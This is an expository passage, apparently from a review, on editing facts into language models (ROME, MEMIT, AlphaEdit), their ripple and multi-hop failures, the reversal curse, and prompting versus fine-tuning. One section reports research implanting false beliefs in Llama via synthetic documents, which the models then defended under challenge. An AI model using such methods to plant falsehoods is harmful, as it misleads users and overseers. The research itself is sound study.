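In real networks, hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01 in the C computed from sampled keys. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only what the sample represents. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, in batches of 100. On edited prompts, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 percent and MEMIT scored 65.7. On similar subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 percent and MEMIT scored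 51.6, but the unedited model had scored 89.5, so the edits still disturbed many facts they should have left alone. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already scored 98.6 percent on edited prompts, AlphaEdit's main advantage was on similar subjects, at 75.5 percent compared with 63.6.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these tests in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got nearly the same three scores for each model. But they couldn't reproduce the reported improvement in how well the edited models' longer texts fit the new facts. They also found that the method worked less well on some newer models and that its performance deteriorated after about 5,000 edits.

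### What an edit needs besides the sentence

To edit a model with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, a person has to supply more than a sentence: they must also specify which words are the subject, which express the relation, and what the new answer is. Because these methods require the new answer, they can't correct a model when nobody knows the right answer yet, as Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) point out in *CoRect*. Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle.

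The morvet sentence would need at least two edits, one for what a morvet is and another for what villagers do with it in autumn. The first would conflict with a safeguard in ROME that is meant to keep the model's predictions after "morvet is a" unchanged. That safeguard makes sense when an edit changes which city a known tower is in, but it hinders an edit that defines a new word.

An edit also requires many exposures to the new fact, although the final change to W happens in one step. To find v\*, the program tries the new answer with 20 random texts over up to 20 rounds of optimisation, which can take about 400 passes through the network. Calculating C beforehand requires a large sample of Wikipedia.

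### Learning from one plain statement

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a task closer to learning from a sentence. For each thing to learn, the model gets one simple statement in plain text, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and is then tested on a longer, more natural paragraph that requires the same knowledge. The six datasets cover capitals, chief executives, stereotypes, the balance between "he" and "she" for various jobs, difficult grammar, and people or things that recently became prominent. For capitals, the model passes if it gives the right city a probability of at least 20 percent.

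They also capped the edited model's loss on general text at 1.001, 1.0001 or 1.00001 times the original loss. For a model with a loss of 3 nats per token, the middle cap allows a rise of only 0.0003 nats. They trained a model on between 20 and 1,000 of the statements together, going through them up to ten times.

MEMIT worked much better when the subject of each statement was marked. Hewitt and colleagues tested it on the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model under the middle cap. With plain text, it raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points for capitals and 1.7 for chief executives. With marked subjects, the gains were 21.0 and 21.8 points. The best method for plain text, on average across Pythia models, was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank.

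The paper's own method, sense fine-tuning, uses a different kind of network, a Backpack with 170 million weights. The Backpack stores several "sense vectors" for each token in its vocabulary and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of them. For each statement, sense fine-tuning picks about ten of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors and trains only those. The table gives the average gain in success rate over the six datasets, in percentage points, from a starting average of 29.6 percent.

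| Largest allowed loss, relative to the original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 1.0001 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.00001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

When training had to leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged, ordinary fine-tuning produced almost no improvement, while sense fine-tuning kept more than half its gain. Hewitt and colleagues also transferred the improvement to GPT-J by adding the difference between the Backpack's predictions before and after training to GPT-J's own. Under the tightest cap, this raised GPT-J's average success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for training GPT-J directly with LoRA, but direct training worked better under the looser caps.

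These gains are much smaller than ROME's scores on CounterFact, but ROME's task was very different. ROME changed one fact at a time and was tested on short prompts, where the new answer only had to be more likely than the old one. Even so, the Backpack's success rate on capitals rose only from 9.9 percent to about 14 percent under the middle cap, so most of the statements still had too little effect to pass.

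The dataset of newly prominent people and things comes closest to learning what a morvet is, because the model is trained on one paragraph about something that may be new to it. No method improved the Backpack's score on it by more than 1.1 points, and most made GPT-J slightly worse. Part of the reason may be that the paragraphs didn't always contain the answers, since GPT-4 wrote them and the questions came from Wikipedia.

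## What edited models do with the new fact

Suppose someone uses ROME to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME does well on tests of whether the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle". A person who believed the tower was in Paris would also place it in France, leave it out of a plan for a weekend in Seattle, and give the same answer in German. Edited models do much worse on tests of this kind. They are also much less accurate on the original question when they have to write the whole answer themselves.

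### Writing the whole answer

Many editing studies score answers with teacher forcing, in which the testing program gives the model all the correct earlier tokens of the answer before the model predicts the next one. One test question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong first name still gets "Horacio" from the program and can then earn credit for "Coppola". The program also ends the answer at the right length.

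Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this help matters. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering collections, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers one at a time. The methods averaged about 96 percent under the usual scoring, but 38.5 percent when an edited Llama 2 model had to write its own answers. ROME scored 58.5 percent on that test. Harder questions explain little of the fall, because the same change of scoring lowered the average on CounterFact from 96.5 to 55.7 percent.

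They then changed the test one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it and gives the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| With instructions in the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Without teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
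| With another language model as judge | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| With the model choosing where to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The largest loss came from edited models failing to stop, often after giving the right answer. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another, asked about April Fools' Day, correctly answered April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The model that repeated Röntgen's name has arguably learned its fact, so the bottom row probably understates retention, but it does show what a user would get.

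Rewording the question lowered the scores further. With ROME in Llama 2, success fell from 58.5 percent on the edited question to 41.1 percent on a paraphrase.

### Facts that should change too

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the ripple effects of an edit, meaning the other facts that must change if the new fact is true. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The questions check six things:

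- Logic: Prince is now Nicholas's sibling as well.
- Facts about the new answer: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- Facts that lead to the subject: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now has Nicholas as a sibling.
- Other names: so does Prince Roger Nelson.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Other relations: Prince's mother is still the same person.

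The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts needed. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the kind of edit. Scores on questions that used another name for the subject never fell below 86.8 percent, so most failures came from other kinds of question. ROME's score on logical consequences in GPT-J was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because the model knows more related facts that need to change.

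The last kind of question revealed a problem with selectivity that CounterFact mostly misses. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6 percent of the questions about the subject's other relations, though it had answered all of them correctly before. ROME did much better at leaving similar subjects unchanged, scoring 75.4 percent on CounterFact. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since RippleEdits requires the model to produce the answer. But ROME also attaches its change to the subject's key, and any question about the Space Needle is likely to produce a similar key.

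Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and by 29 points in LLaMA, which has 7 billion. The comparison is a little uneven because they scored each method only on the edits where it had succeeded. In a sample of failures from LLaMA, 34.5 percent of ROME's were wrong or unrelated answers and 45 percent were refusals to commit, such as "unknown". With the fact in the prompt, the figures were 18 and 71 percent.

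Reversed questions, such as which well-known tower stands in Paris, are even harder for ROME. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so the key at "Space Needle" depends only on the name and the words before it, and a question that starts from Paris may not produce a similar key. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited models that fill in blanks using text on both sides. Their editor stores the fact twice, once under the subject and once under the answer. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in one model and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in another, whereas published editors for ordinary models had gained less than three points. However, the editor writes in the reversed fact separately, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

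### Questions that need two facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that link two, three or four facts. In one test case, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The answer used to be Emeryville, where Pixar is, and should now be Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

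Each case had three phrasings of the question, and the model passed if it answered any of them correctly. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains separately but answered only 40.5 percent of the linked questions, so combining facts was already hard for it. After ROME edits, it could still recall all the separate facts in 84.6 percent of cases, but it answered only 7.4 percent of the linked questions. It therefore combined the facts correctly in at most about 9 percent of the cases where it could recall them all.

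Having the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9 percent, still half the unedited model's score in that format. Zhong and colleagues got 38.9 percent with MeLLo, a method that keeps the new facts in a separate list. The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each, and checks the answers against the list. This largely restored the model's original ability when each case had its own list. With the edits for 3,000 cases in one list, the score fell to 14.2 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for MEMIT.

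He and colleagues traced some of the failures to the order in which a network retrieves facts. To answer "Which country is the Space Needle in?", the network must retrieve the edited fact first and then the country of the new city. To answer "In which city is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair?", it must first identify the tower and then retrieve the edited fact. Each layer runs only once per token, so the first fact has to be available in an earlier layer than the second. The table gives GPT-J's percentage accuracy on two-step questions after ROME edited a single layer.

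| Edited layer | Edited fact needed first | Edited fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

No single layer suits both kinds of question. Edits at late layers also fail on more paraphrases, probably because the subject's key depends more on the wording at those layers. The average cosine similarity between keys from the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

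A third cause is that the edited answer can be too strong, so a model might say "Paris" when the question asks for the country. To measure this, the researchers removed the first-step answer from the model's options. For edits at layer 5, the number of correct final answers rose from 85 to 121, so the first-step answer had been blocking about 30 percent of the 121. In the unedited model, it blocked 3 percent of correct final answers.

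Writing the same fact into six layers at once gave an average accuracy of 31.6 percent on two-step questions, compared with 16.1 percent for the best single layer. But it lowered the score on similar subjects in CounterFact from 76.3 to 17.0 percent and made the model's writing very repetitive.

### The same fact in another language

Verma and colleagues edited facts in English and tested them in four other languages. After AlphaEdit changed CounterFact facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0 percent of cases in English, 89.6 percent in German, 58.7 percent in Hindi, 57.9 percent in Chinese and 54.1 percent in Urdu. ROME and MEMIT scored only 50.8 and 5.2 percent in this setup even in English, so their results are poor evidence about transfer between languages. This is also the lenient kind of score, since a model could pass in Hindi without writing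 the new answer in Hindi.

The editing formula helps explain the pattern. If k₁ is the subject's key in English and k₂ its key in another language, a ROME edit changes the output for k₂ by the English change multiplied by

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, where C is the identity, the bystander key (1, 0) has an α of 0.5, and its output shifted half as much as the edited key's. For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so less than 8% of the change carried over to those languages.

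A stronger signal wouldn't be enough, because the other language may need a change in a different direction. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit makes and r₂ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would make. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part parallel to r₁, which is γr₁, and a perpendicular part r⊥. The squared gap between what the other language needs and what it gets, relative to the squared length of r₁, is then

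(γ − α)² + |r⊥|² ÷ |r₁|²

Suppose r₁ is (2, 0), r₂ is (1, 2) and α is 0.4. Then γ is 0.5 and r⊥ is (0, 2), so the first term is 0.01 and the second is 1. Nearly all the error comes from the direction, and changing α can't remove that part. The researchers found large perpendicular parts in both models they studied. When they trained a model to give the same subject more similar keys in different languages, more of the signal got through, but the edits transferred only somewhat better and the model got worse at other tasks.

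### One edit that ruins a model

A year before QAEdit, the same group (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported a much worse side effect in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. After they used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text, and its scores on three standard tests fell almost to chance. Some CounterFact edits did similar damage in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B.

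They detected the damage with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text. A loss of 3 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 20. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, and the model scored 54.6 percent on PIQA, a test with two options per question. Yet the model passed the usual check that unrelated answers stay the same. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, the model failed that check, although its perplexity was only 68 and it scored 70.8 percent on PIQA.

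*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributes the problem to the original program rather than the method. ROME's formula uses the same key k\* throughout, but the program mixed different versions of it. The formula divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, so a mismatch can make the update much larger. For example, if C is the identity and both keys are (1, 1), the denominator is 2. If one key is (1, −0.9) instead, the denominator is 0.1 and the update becomes twenty times as large. The repaired version made far smaller changes to the weights, and GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits in a row.

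*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested a similar repair on the edits that had ruined models. The models remained stable but mostly failed to give the new answers, because the program had calculated the edits from prompts that began with random text, while the test prompts had none. Adding such text to the test prompts raised GPT-2 XL's success rate to 100 percent, but only to 16.9 percent on paraphrases. The catastrophic damage therefore seems to have been largely a programming fault, and the remaining problem was the ordinary one that edits often don't carry over to paraphrases.

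### A thousand edits in a row

In the QAEdit experiments, Yang and colleagues used a repaired version of ROME to correct the answers to 1,000 questions one after another. Even with the repair, the success rate at the end was 0.1 percent in each of three models when they wrote their own answers. Their answers to unrelated questions also changed almost completely. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's stability over 5,000 edits, although the models and the tests were different.

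Fine-tuning a single layer did better, with an average success rate of 40.5 percent, but it preserved at most 20.4 percent of unrelated answers. GRACE, a method that keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2 percent of the corrected questions right. MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but even then it stayed below 30 percent. When the researchers split 100 edits into five batches, success on the first batch dropped sharply as MEMIT added the others.

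Newer weight-editing methods last longer, but Suresh and Hariharan found that even AlphaEdit deteriorates after about 5,000 edits. The largest recent numbers come from systems that don't write each fact into the weights. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model once to reason from supplied facts. A search program then finds the relevant fact for each question and puts it in the context. They report 89 percent on paraphrases with 20,000 to 30,000 facts. One fact can't overwrite another because both remain as text, but the model needs the search program to find the right one.

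### Two objections to the idea of editing

Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work. Work by He and colleagues offers a possible reason. In 46 percent of the cases they examined, the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens after the edit. ROME may be adding a more probable answer rather than replacing the old one. If so, it would matter less where the old answer is stored.

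In 2024, Hase and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a single edit does not determine which other beliefs should change. If the Space Needle is in Paris, perhaps someone moved it there, or perhaps it was never in Seattle. The edit doesn't specify which, but what the model should believe about Seattle's skyline and the tower's history depends on it.

Some consequences in the ripple tests follow almost necessarily from the edit. If someone is Prince's sibling, for example, Prince is theirs. Others depend on a guess about the rest of the story. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a new team for the footballer Lionel Messi might change his country of residence, but he could commute across a border. A low score on such questions may mean that the model's answers and the benchmark's rest on different assumptions. Differing assumptions don't explain the low scores in MQuAKE, where the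 questions specify the whole chain and the model already knows the unedited links.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, dealt with this problem by replacing the single statement with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact is true. For a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length. They then compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B:

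- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Editing: they broke the description into single statements and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic documents: language models wrote news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents in which the fact was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

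The facts ranged from a plausible story about a golfer to the inverse cube law. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether each model would use this fact when writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The baking temperature affects all three tasks, though none of them states it. Both the prompted model and the model trained on documents usually used the false temperature, while the edited model mostly didn't. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest.

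Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another language model argue with it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes defended it by citing details from the invented world.

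The researchers also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers meant to separate true statements from false ones using a network's activations. The probes often classified facts implanted by documents the same way as genuine knowledge, but not facts supplied in a prompt. Documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science or history. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

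The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for short statements about a named subject. The documents also had an advantage because they came from a description that already included some of the fact's implications. The model may have read a consequence rather than worked it out, although the bakery budget suggests that it could infer some things the text didn't state. Diverse documents also led to better use of the fact than paraphrases of the description did, much as varied examples had helped in the work of O'Neill and colleagues.

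A model trained on the documents alone brought up the new fact when answering unrelated questions, the same failure as the stray "vermilion" in Sun and colleagues' experiments. To prevent this, Slocum and colleagues added the web pages and put a special tag at the start of each synthetic document.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a way of getting similar results from a prompt. The researchers trained a model on a few hundred documents per fact, each time with the fact in the system prompt, to teach it to treat facts placed there as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting. But the model still abandoned the fact when someone argued with it over several turns, and did so more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

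## The same text in the prompt and in training

Researchers can put a text in a model's prompt or train the model on it, then ask the same questions in both cases. When Slocum and colleagues argued with their models, the models gave up facts from a prompt more easily than facts from 40,000 training documents. When nobody argues and the questions only ask what follows from the text, models usually answer better with the text in the prompt. The gap is widest when a question reverses the order in which the text states a fact.

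### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities. In 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, about other people, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order.

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did fairly well on new questions that kept the order it had trained on. It gave the right name for 96.7 percent of the descriptions and the right description for 50.0 percent of the names. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the questions reversed the order, it gave the right description for 0.1 percent of the names and the right name for 0.0 percent of the descriptions.

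Fine-tuning on the name-first facts didn't even make the right name more probable when the model was given the description. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models of four sizes and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. The random name had a slightly higher average log probability in eleven of the models, but no difference was statistically significant.

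The training set also included 30 facts in both orders, which could have taught the models that such statements can be reversed. That didn't help, and neither did a much larger training set or a different model family. But GPT-4 easily reverses a statement when it is in the prompt.

A test with questions about real people gave a similar but weaker result. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to avoid discussing private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

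One simple explanation comes from the gradient. A gradient step on "A morvet is a footbridge" makes "footbridge" more probable after "A morvet is a". It also makes "morvet" slightly more probable after the word "A", but the loss doesn't reward the model for producing "morvet" after a description of the bridge. This fits both the one-way effect of ROME's edits and the dependence on word order that Grosse and colleagues found in pretraining.

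Some statements become false when reversed, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions. For example, every morvet is a footbridge, but most footbridges aren't morvets. A fair test has to use a question that the original statement answers, such as what to call a footbridge that villagers take down every autumn. Berglund and colleagues did this by writing each description to fit only one person.

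### Does it persist?

Models that learn by predicting the next token still showed the reversal curse in 2026. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on collections in which many facts appeared in both orders and a held-out group appeared in only one. Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights, answered almost none of the reversed questions about the held-out group.

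A different training objective helped. Before each statement, the researchers put a copy with some words blanked out, so that the model had to fill in the blanks as it predicted the complete statement. Gemma's accuracy rose to 45.0 percent on the reversed celebrity questions and to 16.7 percent on reversed comparisons between nonsense words. BERT, an older and much smaller model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, scored 86.4 and 60.2 percent. All four scores fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the word that the reversed question asked for.

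So the models had to practise producing the name from the description before they could do it. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the new objective had joined the two directions into one stored fact. They found that the networks' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were no closer than one would expect of separate facts. They then subtracted one vector from the other and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the results from differences between unrelated facts. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't tell them apart. This suggests that the two directions are stored separately, much as they are by Guo and colleagues' editor, which deliberately writes each fact twice, although a linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection.

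Other work suggests that the cause is word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0 percent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. This eased the problem but doubled the number of training tokens.

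### A direct comparison

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two routes more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, for 200 to 1,000 steps of 8 or 16 examples each, or put the documents in the model's context. In both cases, they scored multiple-choice answers by the probability the model assigned to each one, without listing the options in the prompt.

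They used four main collections:

- The invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, in 3,600 training examples.
- A hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples.
- Sixty-nine small syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test is whether the model concludes that all troff are yomp.
- A nonsense version of a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, spread over 2,200 short articles. If "gruds" stands for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, an article might say that gruds are abmes and another that abmes are warm-blooded, with a nonsense word for "warm-blooded" too.

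On the reversed celebrity questions, the model was nearly perfect with the documents in its context, but close to zero after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose the names it had learned to produce in training. On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance but clearly worse than putting the text in the prompt.

The gap was narrower for the hierarchy. Fine-tuning alone gave some success on reversals, perhaps because other articles gave indirect evidence for the same conclusion. A model that has read that eagles have wings has some basis for calling an eagle a bird, even if it has only seen "birds include eagles". The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, and the prompt helped very little with these.

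Putting the documents in the prompt had weaknesses too. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense made the model noticeably worse at using the documents. Long contexts also caused interference, so for the largest collections the researchers supplied only an eighth of the documents. And a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some questions, including the syllogisms. The advantage of context seems limited to models that are good at using it, which matters because the early experiments on training often used small models.

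Lampinen and colleagues also invented a procedure called "derivatoids", a distorted version of taking a derivative, in which sin becomes "meep" and a term c·xᵉ becomes (c + e)·xᵉ⁺². With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. With more examples, fine-tuning improved steadily while prompting stayed about the same. They call this part of the work preliminary.

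### Context as a temporary weight change

If a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, one can ask which change to the weights would have had the same effect. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a formula for it. In each block of the network, the attention layer passes a vector to the feed-forward layer, whose first matrix is W. Let a be that vector when the context is missing and a′ the vector when it is present. The block gives the same output without the context if W changes by

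ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa cancels |a|². The changed matrix therefore turns a into Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′, which is the original matrix's output when the context is present. ΔW has rank one, and of all the changes to W that produce this output, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. It is also ROME's formula with C set to the identity, a as the key and Wa′ as the value, although ROME edits the second matrix of the pair.

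The proof works for any layer that can read a context, as long as a isn't zero. Real networks also carry each block's input past the block, so the equivalent change includes an added vector as well as the matrix. Dherin and colleagues tested this full version on a ten-layer network trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the context and with the altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, again with rank-one changes, and leaves models trained on language to future work.

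However, a and a′ depend on the question. Suppose W is the identity matrix, and the morvet sentence changes the attention output for one question from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The formula gives ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. For another question, the sentence changes the output from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the formula gives [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The sum of these matrices, [[0, 1], [2, 0]], works for both questions. For a third question, unrelated to morvets, the attention output is (1, 1) with or without the sentence, but adding the combined matrix to W would change the result from (1, 1) to (2, 3). Since the two morvet questions determine all four entries of ΔW, no fixed change to W reproduces the sentence's effect for all three questions.

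A network with thousands of dimensions has room for more questions, but the difficulty is the same, and the exact change has to be recalculated for every token the model writes. Dherin and colleagues calculated the changes for up to 100 sample inputs and found the single fixed matrix that fitted them best. As the sample grew, this matrix approximated the context's effect better, even on inputs outside the sample. However, their network had one layer and did linear regression, where all the questions are of one kind.

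They also show that the sequence of changes, as the network reads each context token, can be written as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, because any sequence of changes can be written that way. Their regression experiments are more informative, because the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples.

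None of this explains why a network can handle reversals when the text is in the prompt but not when it was trained on the text. The formula also holds for a network with random weights, which can't handle reversals either way. The difference is that the implicit change is computed after the network has both the text and the question, whereas a gradient step makes one change before there is a question.

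### Training a model to learn from one step

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, tried to prepare a model so that an ordinary gradient step would do more. This preparation is called metatraining. For each practice text, the program does the following:

1. It gives the original model the text and a question, and records the probabilities of its answer.
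2. It takes one gradient step on the text alone with the model under training.
3. It asks that model the question without the text, and measures how far its answer probabilities are from the recorded ones.
4. It adjusts the weights from before step 2 so that this distance would be smaller. A further term in the loss preserves general language ability.

The model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, improved at reversed questions but was still better at unreversed ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on two other tests. SQuAD consists of questions about passages. In the WikiText test, the model continues an article after a gradient step on the article's first part. The last column shows results when the gradient step was limited to a low-rank change. The runs in the table used correct answers as targets, but using the prompted model's own answers gave nearly the same scores.

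| Test | Text in the prompt | One step, no metatraining | One step, metatrained | One low-rank step, metatrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.7 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| WikiText | 43.0 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

On SQuAD, metatraining closed 28 percent of the gap between training on the passage with an ordinary step and putting the passage in the prompt. With the low-rank step, it closed about 60 percent. Training on an irrelevant passage made the answers worse, so the model was using the passage's content.

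The one step depends on a lot of earlier practice. The SQuAD model had practised on about 82,000 examples in batches of 16, or some 5,100 updates, and the WikiText model on about 344,000 examples. This takes little computing by the standards of the field, since most of the experiments took several hours on a single processor. But what the model learned was narrow. After practising on WikiText, it scored 47.8 percent on SQuAD, almost the same as without metatraining.

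It also worked less well with several texts at once. When the SQuAD model had to take in 16 passages instead of one, its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 39.6 percent, below the 42.6 percent of a model with no metatraining. Metatraining with 16 passages at a time raised accuracy to 46.6 percent.

### Writing out the consequences first

Another approach keeps the same training method and expands the text. Allen-Zhu and Li had already noted that models could barely use facts that appeared in their training text in only one wording. Lampinen and colleagues went further by having a language model write out what follows from each text. The model rephrased and reversed every sentence. Then, with the whole collection in its context, it went through the documents one at a time and listed the conclusions that each supported in combination with the others.

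Fine-tuning on the enlarged collection did about as well as the prompt on the reversed celebrity questions and often better on the hierarchy. The original text already implied everything in the added text, but the added text stated the reversals explicitly, so the model no longer had to infer them during training. For the collection of 2,200 articles, the second kind of expansion could require the model to read the full collection up to 2,200 times.

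Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences also helped. The researchers suggest that when a document states the same thing several ways, the earlier versions make the later ones easy to predict, so the later ones produce only small gradients. Lampinen and colleagues compare their method to synthetic continued pretraining, in which a language model picks out the people and things in a document and writes new text about the links between them.

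Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes invented events between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan with a given wind speed and the floods it causes. Because the events are set in the future, they contradict much less of what a model has already learned than an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania. That edit leaves it unclear whether England can still win a European football championship.

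Their training method, Synapse, starts from a list of facts. GPT-4.1 writes news articles about these facts, along with questions that each have a good answer and a bad one. The bad answers are out of date, made up, or needless refusals. Some questions are unanswerable, and the good answer to those is to decline. The model trains on the articles and then on the pairs of answers. Each step on the pairs makes the good answer more probable relative to the bad one. The table shows how much text this took.

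| Facts | Articles | Words in articles | Answer pairs | Words per fact | Pairs per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 11,489 | 2,231 | 574 | 112 |
| 150 | 90 | 101,283 | 9,454 | 675 | 63 |
| 542 | 210 | 235,196 | 28,044 | 434 | 52 |
| 1,536 | 345 | 352,521 | 83,385 | 230 | 54 |

The researchers also mixed in a roughly equal number of general pairs to protect the model's other abilities. That comes to more than 100 training pairs per fact for the 542 facts, in addition to the articles.

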